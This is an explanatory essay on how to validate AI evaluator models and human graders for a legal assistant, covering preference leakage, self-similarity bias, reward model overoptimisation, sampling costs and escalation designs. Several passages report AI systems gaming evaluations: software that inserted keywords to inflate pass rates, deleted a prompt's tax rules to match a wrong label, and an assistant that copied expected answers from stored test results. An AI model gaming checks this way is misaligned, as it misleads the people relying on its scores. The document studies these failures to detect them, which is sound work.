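The upper end of that range is possible because a model can outperform the one that labeled its training data. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, in 12 pairs. The larger models gained most on tasks where they differed most from the model that supplied the labels, presumably because each had learned things the other hadn't. Training on a model's labels is therefore not a flaw in itself, but a test based on that model's labels would mark an evaluator down wherever it avoided the model's mistakes.

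### Model labels inside a human standard

A standard can also start out human and end up mostly model-made. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes software that repeatedly rewrites an AI system's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. One of the systems was an evaluator model that rated the code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the directories. Wahi's team then tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi admits that this is an example of the problem the paper is about, but says the alternative was having no benchmark.

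The 0.3 points are weak evidence about those 39 labels, because they describe the directories on which the team tuned the model. With one set of instructions, tuned on the 15 human-scored directories, the evaluator matched the label exactly on 12 of those 15 (80%) but on only 28 of all 54 (51.9%). If the 12 matches held, it matched only 16 of the 39 model-made labels (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but bad labels would produce the same drop, and nobody can tell the two apart until an engineer scores some of the 39 directories.

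Wahi's most successful change to the evaluator was asking for the reasons before the score, which raised the number of directories where the score exactly matched the label from 23 to 28. But most of the labels came from a model, so here too the evaluator may partly have become better at imitating that model.

Models can also be used at an earlier stage, to draft reference answers for experts to correct. This saves time, but a lawyer correcting a draft can easily miss an exception that the draft omits. The firm should get its drafts from a model unrelated to the assistant. It should also have lawyers write a few reference answers from scratch, and check that the assistant scores about the same against these as against the corrected drafts.

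### Preference leakage

Suppose the firm's assistant was trained on answers by GPT-4o, and the firm also uses GPT-4o as its evaluator. The evaluator may reward habits that the assistant picked up from it. This differs from self-preference in the usual sense because the evaluator isn't grading its own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. Each set of answers trained a separate copy of a small model, which had no earlier training on other models' answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers to questions from two public benchmarks. For each student,

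leakage = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate,

where the average is over the two evaluators in the comparison. If GPT-4o gives its student 62% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the leakage is 24%. The leakage score for a pair is the mean over its two students.

The score fell as the relationship became more distant. These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini, with Mistral 7B as the student:

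| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The evaluator itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the evaluator's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the evaluator's series | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series by the same company | 2.8% |

Leakage also rose with the share of model-written answers in the training data, and no amount was clearly safe. Leakage was much lower, at 5.2%, when the large models supplied only preferences between answers.

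The effect was not universal. Between GPT-4o and Llama, the score was about zero with one student model and 1.7% with another. These low scores don't prove that the two evaluators were fair, because the score only compares evaluators with each other and would not reveal that both had overrated the same student. Without human verdicts, a high score might mean only that the two evaluators have different but equally reasonable preferences.

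A smaller test with human preferences helps to settle this. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers in which one came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the related model's answer more often than it wrongly preferred the other one, by 17.8 percentage points. Correcting its scores with a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points, but changing the prompt didn't help.

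Much of the leakage seems to come from style. The evaluators were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, yet a small classifier trained on the answers identified the right student 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. But rewriting did not improve results in the test with human preferences, so the firm shouldn't rely on it alone.

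### Evaluators that favour similar models

Two models may resemble each other without any known link. Goel and colleagues measured similarity as how often two models give the same answer beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, using a statistic built like kappa. Nine evaluator models, without an answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions. All nine gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score.

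Some of that correlation is legitimate, because accurate models tend to give the same correct answers. After an adjustment for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the evaluator. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had known answers, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

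This may be shared error rather than favouritism, though the score is inflated either way. An evaluator that treats a wrong answer as correct will accept it from any model that gives it, and similar models give the same wrong answers. The models tested were from 2024, but Goel and colleagues also found, as did Kim and colleagues, that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models improve, so choosing an evaluator from another company is unlikely to solve the problem.

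### Human graders who ask an AI

Human verdicts are not independent of AI if the graders use language models to reach them. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West estimated that between 33% and 46% of Mechanical Turk workers doing a summarising task used a language model. Grading is a different task, and lawyers who grade may be more careful than crowd workers, but they also have more reason to look something up.

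To see how far this could distort a validation, suppose the firm's lawyers are right 80% of the time, its evaluator is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the answers. If the lawyers instead copy the evaluator's verdict on a random 40% of answers, agreement rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 79%, while the lawyers' own accuracy slips to 78%. The evaluator looks much better, although it is still right 75% of the time.

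Lawyers who consult a different model cause a weaker version of the same problem, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Banning AI outright may be unrealistic, because legal databases with AI search are part of normal practice. The firm can at least have lawyers record a verdict before they consult anything, then list whatever they consult afterwards.

### Training a model to please its evaluator

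Every loop so far makes a score misleading at one moment. Training the assistant against the evaluator makes it more misleading over time.

Suppose 60% of the assistant's drafts are acceptable and the evaluator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. The developer lets the assistant write several independent drafts and submit the first one the evaluator accepts, or the last if it accepts none:

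| Drafts allowed | Evaluator's score | Truly acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 60% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% |
| 3 | 96% | 79% |
| 5 | over 99% | 82% |

The answers improve, but true quality stops at 82% because 18% of accepted drafts are bad. In this example the evaluator's mistakes are random. If the evaluator instead consistently overrates some kind of bad answer, such as one with a long list of irrelevant cases, training can make that kind more common, and true quality can fall.

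Nisan Stiennon and colleagues saw such a fall with human graders in 2020. They trained a model to write summaries that a reward model rated highly. As training went on, people liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model's predicted rating kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, measured the pattern systematically. Human grades at every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They used its preferences to train a second reward model, the proxy, then trained a language model to score highly on the proxy and tracked the scores from both reward models.

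The gold score followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's outputs from the original's. For reinforcement learning,

gold score = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy, and the score starts at zero. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). By the time d is about 2.7 times as large, the whole gain has gone. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the curve is predictable. A penalty for moving too far from the original model did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance.

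*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the calculation. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The resulting law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and gold scores could again level off or fall beyond a certain amount of optimisation.

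All three studies therefore measure true quality with another model. This is enough to show that a proxy and its source diverge during training, because the gold model is the source by definition, but it doesn't show where human approval would peak. A gold model may share blind spots with its proxy, in which case that peak would come earlier than the curve suggests.

Wahi saw the same thing happen in a working system. One evaluator compared an assistant's reasons for flagging a contract clause with a human reviewer's reasons. It favoured explanations containing certain keywords, so the optimising software added an instruction to include them in every explanation. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant was no better at finding faulty clauses. In another case, a data error had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The assistant correctly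 disagreed with that label, so the software deleted the tax rules from the assistant's instructions to make its output match.

The firm can detect this by having lawyers blind-grade a small random sample of the assistant's outputs at each stage of training. If the evaluator's scores keep rising but the lawyers' grades have stopped improving, further training is probably only teaching the assistant to score well with the evaluator.

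### Outputs beyond the graders' competence

Even careful, independent experts are a poor standard for work they can't follow. Suppose 100 of the firm's questions are so hard that its lawyers can't tell good answers from bad ones and accept half of them. The lawyers would accept about 50 answers from an assistant that gets 50 right and about 50 from one that gets 90 right, so their verdicts wouldn't show that the second assistant is better.

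METR faces this problem when it tests whether AI can do AI research. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. On tasks with checkable answers, METR rates difficulty by how long people take, which gives a clear trend. People have to grade work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks.

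In one case, AI models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can apparently be near the bar without being worth using, so it is hard to turn these grades into a trend. But the standard isn't circular, because the graders design evaluations themselves and know what they need.

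In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The material appears to be the dataset of rated arguments that METR also used in its September 2026 evaluation of Opus 5.5. Human ratings are a reasonable standard while models are clearly worse than the raters. Once a model is better than the raters, it will lose marks wherever it catches a flaw they missed, because this is scored the same way as a mistake.

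METR's conclusions are less firm where it can't check answers. It considers Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but is uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research, and thinks this unlikely. Checkable tasks have limits too. In June 2026 METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. But on an open-ended research task, METR saw the model choose poor measures of success.

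These assessments also depend on people, including those at the company whose model is being assessed. METR based its view of Mythos 5.2 partly on a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic, the model's developer, which could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR discloses this, so readers can take it into account.

### Is it enough to have validated the standard once?

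Defenders of model-made standards often argue that the standards have been checked against human judgments. On this view, an evaluator that matched experts in the past can stand in for them now, just as a laboratory can trust a thermometer after comparing it with a better one.

The defence is reasonable if the evaluator was checked on cases that played no part in building it and is now grading similar work. Wahi's model-made labels fail the first condition. The sample was also very small. Twelve matches out of 15 is 80%, but even if the cases had been chosen at random, the 95% interval would run from about 52% to 96%. The later 51.9% should therefore not have been a great surprise.

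The second condition is harder to meet, because an evaluator's errors depend on whose answers it grades. An evaluator validated on an unrelated assistant's answers will look fair, but it can become biased when the firm buys an assistant trained on the evaluator's own writing. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large's verdicts were moderately informative about one model's answers and almost uninformative about another's. Training an assistant against an evaluator can make the evaluator less accurate, because the assistant in effect learns how the evaluator works. A vendor can also replace the model behind the evaluator overnight.

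A validation applies only to the evaluator version, the kind of question and the kind of assistant it covered. The firm should repeat it when any of these changes, and after any training that used the evaluator's scores. If the firm can't afford new expert labels, it should describe the result as agreement with a model.

### Standards from outside the loop

Expert labels kept out of all training are the most direct remedy. They remove the circularity when a model wrote the evaluator's training labels, and they reveal over-training and favouritism towards related assistants. They don't help if the experts themselves consulted an AI. Wahi split each of the larger test sets once, let the optimising software see only one part, and took only an overall pass rate from the other. On the largest set, one round of changes raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and 10.5 points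 on the 19 hidden ones. The similar gains are encouraging, but 10.5 points is only two hidden cases. A hidden set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a developer who keeps choosing whichever version does best on it is slowly training on it.

Later events can break every loop, since a judge's ruling on a claim doesn't depend on which model approved the advice. However, such events arrive late, and a client can lose with good advice or win with bad. If only accepted answers go to clients, later events may reveal some of the bad answers the grader accepted, but never the good answers it rejected.

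Formal and physical checks avoid every kind of circularity for whatever they cover. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows, a program either runs or crashes, and a laboratory can make the compound an AI proposed. The firm can use software to confirm that a cited case exists. In Wahi's system, fixed rules could overrule the evaluator model's approval, and they blocked or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. One of those changes had replaced an evaluator's whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring software filled in a 3 for each missing grade, and the measured error fell because the 3s were closer to the human average than the old grades.

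But a fixed rule can be badly chosen. Another of Wahi's checks required the assistant's quotation to share at least half its words with the reviewer's, and it failed correct quotations that left out boilerplate. People have to choose what a check covers, and if a model writes the checks, the standard becomes circular again.

Planting errors gives the firm answers whose correct verdict is known without asking a grader. It can take 50 answers that lawyers accepted, replace a valid case that each conclusion depends on with an overruled one, and mix the altered answers in with the rest. If the evaluator rejects only 30 of them, its specificity for this fault is about 60%, and that estimate doesn't depend on who wrote its training labels. The same answers can test lawyers who use AI, because a fault that their AI misses will lead them to accept a bad answer too. This removes the circularity in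 the labels and among the human graders, but only for the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Subtle errors are harder to invent, and asking a model to invent them is risky if it is related to the evaluator.

A test case with a wrong expected answer can also reveal that an assistant is copying answers. One of Wahi's contract tests mistakenly required the assistant to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. An assistant that worked out its own answers would fail that case, yet some runs passed all 47. The assistant had found stored results from earlier tests and was copying the expected answers from them. Without access to those files, it passed 68.1% of the cases. Wahi now includes such impossible cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score.

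### Rewarding honest reports without an answer key

Economists have tried to make graders report honestly when nobody can check them. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which asks each person for a verdict and for a prediction of how others will answer. A verdict earns

log(actual share who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean, and a second term rewards accurate predictions. Verdicts that are more common than people predicted therefore score well.

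Suppose 100 lawyers grade an answer that relies on an overruled case. Sixty don't know about the later decision, so they accept the answer and predict that 20% of their colleagues will reject it. The other 40 know about the decision and reject the answer, but they expect many others to miss the problem, so they predict 35% rejections. The geometric mean of the predictions is 25% for rejection and 73.6% for acceptance, while 40% actually reject the answer and 60% accept it. Each lawyer who rejects it scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each who accepts it scores log(0.60/0.736) = −0.20. Rejection is more common than the lawyers predicted, which is a clue that the majority is wrong.

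Prelec proved that honesty is the best strategy when everyone else is honest, given certain assumptions about how people infer others' opinions from their own. People tend to treat holding a view as evidence that others hold it too, so they should expect their view to be more common than people predict on average. The proof also requires many graders, so it doesn't apply to a panel of three lawyers.

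Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, works with smaller groups. It pays a grader according to how well their report predicts another grader's. The simplest version pays for agreement, so graders can earn the maximum if they all accept every answer. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction that subtracts the rate at which two graders agree when judging different answers, so that graders who accept everything earn nothing.

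Both methods apply to human graders, so neither breaks the loops in which models write labels or resemble each other. They also don't reliably stop graders from copying an AI. Suppose two lawyers are each right 80% of the time, on a set where 60% of answers are acceptable. If they grade honestly, they agree on 68% of answers. Their verdicts on mismatched answers, where each lawyer grades a different one, would agree 51% of the time, and subtracting that leaves a score of 17 points. If both copy the same evaluator, which accepts 66% of answers, they always agree and only 55 points are subtracted, so they score 45. The truth serum has a related weakness. If everyone copies the AI and expects others to do so, every verdict is exactly as common as predicted and all the graders score zero. The firm could use these rules to encourage effort, but only among lawyers who grade without a shared AI.

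## What does each source cost, and which suits which task?

A lawyer's verdict on one answer costs tens of dollars, and an evaluator model's costs about fifteen cents. The cost gap between whole evaluations is much smaller, because somebody also has to set the evaluation up, check the verdicts, and repeat some of the work for each new model.

Setup can take longer than grading. In *Legal Research Bench*, writing a question with its model answer and rubric took about four attorney-hours. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to grade an answer, they could grade twelve in that time. The rubric therefore saves time only after about twelve assistants have answered the question, or four if three lawyers would otherwise grade each answer. The law firm already has its questions, so it would start saving time somewhat sooner.

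Most checks on an evaluator model need only computing time. Before anyone relies on one, Norman and colleagues recommend, as a minimum, reporting kappa beside raw agreement, running each comparison in both orders, repeating it at least three times, and using two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness. The firm also needs its lawyers' verdicts on its own answers, and 200 verdicts would take 67 hours. It should keep these answers and have the evaluator regrade them regularly, because vendors sometimes change a hosted model without telling anyone.

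### What people and models charge

Pay for expert graders varies widely. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train and grade AI models, gives an average of $86 an hour on its website, according to Fortune (2026). Its advert *Business Domain Expert* offers $60 to $80 an hour to people who complete a business task themselves and then rank five AI attempts at it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a price comparison by the job board AITraining.jobs, found that advertised rates for law, medicine and finance in early December 2026 ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* gives an average of $31 an hour for graders without special expertise, though that average includes some specialists.

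The 21 evaluator models that Norman and colleagues tested had list prices of $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens in April 2026. The researchers left out the price of output because the models wrote only short verdicts. Evaluators that reason at length write far more, so the calculations below include output tokens, at an assumed five times the price of input tokens.

Grading one model on GDPval's 220 human-graded tasks takes 1,980 comparisons, with three graders for each of three attempts per task. At one hour per comparison, that is almost a full working year for one person, and at $86 an hour it costs about $170,000.

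An estimate of one hour per expert review is probably too low. Patwardhan and colleagues report that an expert's first review of a question took 109 minutes on average. They put the cost of that review at $86, based on median wages for the occupations, but think people this experienced would charge more on the market. Later reviews of the same question should be quicker because the expert already knows the files.

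If each comparison by the evaluator model uses 100,000 input tokens (the request, the reference files and both pieces of work) and 10,000 output tokens, it costs $0.75 at the highest price on the list. All 1,980 comparisons then cost $1,485, less than 1% of the experts' bill. At the lowest price, they cost $45. Nine comparisons per task also make less sense for a model, because it tends to repeat its verdicts. Judging each of the 660 attempts twice, once with the two pieces of work in each order, would cost $990 at the highest price.

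OpenAI's evaluator can't grade 12 of the tasks. Having experts grade them would cost about $9,300, six times as much as the model's work on the full set.

Cheaper grading can also change what a benchmark measures. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which Gemini 3 Pro compares AI models' work with each other's. This ranks the models but can't show how often a model matches a professional, because no human work is included. For APEX-Agents, a benchmark of 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, experts write rubrics and a model applies them. Brand and Burnham find this reasonable because the rubrics consist of fairly objective facts.

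### Three designs for $10,000

Suppose the firm has $10,000 to find out how many of its 1,000 answers are acceptable, and 600 actually are. The costs and error rates here are assumptions. A lawyer charges $120 an hour and takes 20 minutes per answer, or $40 per verdict. A non-expert charges $31 an hour and takes six minutes per answer, or $3.10 per verdict. The evaluator model costs $0.15 per answer, plus $1,800 for the 15 hours a lawyer spends writing and testing its instructions.

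The evaluator accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones. Non-experts accept 85% of good answers but reject only half of the bad ones, because they can't tell when a fluent answer gets the law wrong. Lawyers accept 95% of good answers and reject 90% of bad ones.

| Design | Cost | 95% margin of error | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers grade 250 random answers once | $10,000 | ±5.3 points | +1 point |
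| Three non-experts grade every answer, majority decides | $9,300 | ±2.3 points | +16 points |
| Evaluator grades every answer, lawyers grade 200 at random | $9,950 | ±4.8 points | +1 point |

The non-experts give the most precise but least accurate result. Their majority vote would give a score of about 76%, and a second group like them would give nearly the same score. If they share mistakes, the vote corrects fewer of their wrong rejections, and the score is closer to 71%. The remaining $700 would pay for 17 lawyer verdicts, too few to measure the non-experts' bias.

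The third design uses the tuned prediction-powered estimate, so it has the same bias as the lawyers' verdicts, about one point. Without the 200 lawyer verdicts, the firm would save $8,000 and report 66%, and it could not tell that this was six points too high.

The evaluator saves surprisingly little money. Lawyers alone would have to grade 289 answers, for $11,560, to get a margin of ±4.8 points, so the evaluator saves about $1,600 the first time and $3,400 for each later assistant, when its instructions already exist. On a budget below about $5,600, the firm would get a more precise first result by spending everything on lawyers. The evaluator does give a verdict on every answer, which the first design doesn't, but those verdicts are much less reliable than the overall score. It would accept about 96 bad answers among the 800 that no lawyer has read.

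These margins apply to the 1,000 answers themselves. For the assistant's performance on future questions of the same kind, they widen to ±6.1, ±2.6 and ±5.6 points.

### More answers or more graders?

With a fixed number of verdicts, the firm can grade many answers once or fewer answers several times. Let k be the total number of verdicts and m the number per answer, so that k/m answers get graded. Let B be the variance in quality between answers and W the variance between graders' verdicts on the same answer. If the graders' mistakes are independent,

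variance of the average = (mB + W) / k.

The graders' noise contributes W/k however the firm divides the verdicts, but the first term grows with m, so grading each answer once always gives the most precise average. With 600 verdicts, B = 0.15 and W = 0.09, grading 600 answers once gives a margin of ±3.9 points, and grading 200 answers three times gives ±5.9.

The same advice applies to comparing two systems. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the better of two yes-or-no classifiers. The rough argument is that a majority of three labels is more accurate than one label, which widens the measured gap between the classifiers by a factor of at most 1.5. Using those labels on three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. The proof covers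 only large budgets, but a numerical search through nearly five billion smaller cases found no exception.

The theorem can fail if labelling mistakes systematically favour the worse system, or if new items are expensive. If an item costs C to create and a verdict costs c, the best number of verdicts per item for estimating an average is

m = √((W/B) × (C/c)).

If a question takes four hours to write and 20 minutes to grade, C/c is 12. With the same values of B and W as before, m is 2.7, so two or three graders per answer would be sensible. The firm's answers already exist, so it should have every answer graded once before adding second grades.

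GDPval's nine comparisons per task are harder to justify for a single score. Assuming verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,980 comparisons give a margin of error of about ±4.1 points. One comparison per task would give about ±6.6 points at a ninth of the cost.

Repeated grading is useful for other purposes. A single lawyer's mistakes may not cancel out in the pass rate, and a second verdict on some answers shows how often lawyers disagree. The firm also needs more graders if it wants to know how opinion divides. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) simulated evaluations using real ratings of material such as toxic comments, and found that 1,000 verdicts or fewer could be enough for at least one measure on every dataset, almost always with more than ten people per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend adding items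 to compare a model with the majority verdict, and adding raters to capture the range of opinion.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found a similar pattern when predicting how a panel will label emotions in conversations. A second extra label on an item improved the prediction only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 settings tested, spreading a fixed budget across items worked better than concentrating it on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14.

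The 1,000-verdict figure is optimistic because it treats every rating as independent, when the same person usually rates many items. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept track of who rated each item in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, the number of ratings needed to separate two models on a set of toxic comments rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures. The worse model in that simulation had 30% of its responses scrambled, so telling two similar models apart would take many more ratings.

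### Letting the model decide the clear cases

A mixed design can leave clear cases to the evaluator model and refer doubtful ones to people. The difficulty is deciding how confident the model must be to judge a case alone. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set this threshold in *Trust or Escalate* using about 500 pairs of AI answers that people had already compared.

The method measures confidence by asking the model for the same verdict up to five times, each time with different examples of human preferences in the prompt to simulate a different annotator. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. The method then starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the verdicts above the threshold differ from the human ones and calculates how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be.

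Suppose the firm will tolerate 10% disagreement between the model and the lawyers. The model's confidence is at least 0.9 on about 200 of the labelled answers, and its labels differ from the lawyers' on 12 of them, or 6%. The true rate could plausibly be almost 9%, which is still under the limit, so a threshold of 0.9 is acceptable. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 covers about 300 answers, with 27 disagreements. That is 9%, but the true rate could be over 11%, so the firm keeps the threshold at 0.9.

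The method guarantees that at least 90% of calibration sets will produce a threshold that keeps disagreement below the limit. In 1,000 trials on Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement, it met the target 91% of the time. It decided 63% of the comparisons, using GPT-4 for 17.5% of its verdicts and cheaper models for the rest. But querying each model five times made this version almost three times as expensive as querying GPT-4 once per comparison. With one query per model and a target of 80%, the method cost 21.5% as much as GPT-4 and decided 78% of the comparisons.

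In the original method, a doubtful case goes to a stronger model and gets no verdict if no model is confident. The firm would send doubtful cases to its lawyers instead. If the evaluator is confident about 60% of answers, the lawyers would grade 500 answers for calibration and about 200 of the other 500. This would cost $28,000, compared with $40,000 for grading all 1,000. For the next assistant, they would grade only about 400 answers, for $16,000, provided the threshold still holds. Jung and colleagues found that it usually did for chatbots left out of the calibration set, but those chatbots all came from the same website.

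Referred cases also tend to be harder for people. On the comparisons the models did not judge, an average of 82% of human annotators chose the majority answer, compared with 90% on the rest. One lawyer's verdict may therefore not be enough for a referred case.

The guarantee covers average agreement with people, not correctness. If the evaluator lacks the information that a court has overruled a case, all five simulated annotators will probably accept an answer that relies on that case, and confidence will be high. Such answers could make up the firm's entire 10% allowance. If the lawyers who graded the calibration set also missed the later ruling, their verdicts would count as agreement with the evaluator and even lower the threshold. To find these mistakes, lawyers should regrade a random sample of the confident verdicts and check every citation. A sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including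 at least one mistake if 10% of those verdicts are wrong, but only a 45% chance if 2% are.

A firm that only needs the overall score can give every answer some chance of expert review, even when the verdict is confident, with a higher chance for doubtful ones. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) describes this method. It weights each correction by the inverse of the answer's chance of review, which keeps the score unbiased. If clear answers have a 5% chance of review, a mistake found in one counts 20 times.

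They also calculate what share of answers should go to experts if all have the same chance:

share = √((evaluator's cost / expert's cost) × E / (V − E)),

where E is the evaluator's average squared error and V is the variance of the experts' verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, E is simply the evaluator's error rate. With the firm's figures, E is 0.18 and V is 0.24, so lawyers should grade about 11% of the answers. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of answers. On the firm's 1,000 it would use only about 106 lawyer verdicts, so any money left over should go on new questions or, if there are none, on more lawyer verdicts.

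If E is nearly as large as V or larger, the evaluator isn't worth using in this way. When 90% of an assistant's answers are acceptable, V is only 0.09, so even an evaluator that is right 90% of the time isn't accurate enough, though calibrating its scores first may help. In an experiment on Chatbot Arena, Angelopoulos and colleagues reached a typical error of five points for about 40% of the usual budget, but the "expert" was a larger AI model. On a set with human labels, choosing doubtful answers more often was only slightly better than choosing at random, because the evaluator's confidence was a poor guide to where it was wrong.

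### Which source for which task?

The figures in this table use the same assumptions as the $10,000 budget.

| | Expert panel | Several non-experts | Evaluator model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per answer | $40 for each lawyer | $9.30 for three people | $0.15, plus setting up |
| Speed for 1,000 answers | 333 hours of work per lawyer | 300 hours, shared among many people | Minutes to hours |
| Repeatability | A new panel may be stricter or more lenient | Fairly good with the same recruitment and instructions | High until the vendor changes the model |
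| Main error | Disagreement, and faults that take too long to find | Shared lack of knowledge | Biases that recur and vary with the system under test |
| Check before use | Qualifications, independence and agreement before discussion | Accuracy on answers that experts have graded | Both error rates on the firm's own answers, order effects and links to the assistant |

An evaluator model suits early development, when a team may want to compare twenty versions of an assistant in a month. Grading 1,000 answers from each version would cost about $3,000 with the model, while having lawyers grade 250 answers from each would cost $200,000. Successive versions of one assistant tend to make similar mistakes, so the evaluator's bias affects their scores about equally. The team still needs a small set of fresh expert verdicts now and then, because a version can score higher by matching the evaluator's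 biases without giving better answers.

Experts should grade systems that are close in quality, unless every question has a reliable answer key. An evaluator model's bias can differ between two systems by more than the true gap between them, as it did in Fiedler's study, and grading more answers doesn't reduce that difference. Both systems should answer the same questions, and the same lawyer should grade both answers to a question without knowing which system wrote which. Suppose the true gap is three points and the lawyers give the two systems different verdicts on 20% of questions. Reducing the margin of error to three points then takes about 850 questions, so the money is best spent on one verdict per answer for as many questions as possible. The evaluator model can still improve the comparison through a prediction-powered estimate that uses separate expert labels for each system.

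For a high-stakes release decision, a single dangerous answer may matter more than the average. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts review the GDPval work on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, and roughly 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis. Random samples can easily miss such rare faults. If ten of the firm's 1,000 answers are dangerous, a sample of 200 will miss all ten about 11% of the time. The evaluator should therefore read every answer and flag anything suspicious, even if that means many false alarms. Several experts should then judge the flagged answers and a random sample of the rest, since the evaluator will miss some kinds of fault completely.

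Contested value questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, need a large and varied group of people. Three lawyers have no special authority on these, and a panel of AI models reproduces the spread of human opinion only about as well as two to four people would. If fifteen people each rated 100 items at six minutes per item, they would cost $4,650 at $31 an hour. The evaluators should choose people who represent those the answers will affect, and publish the vote split as well as the majority verdict.
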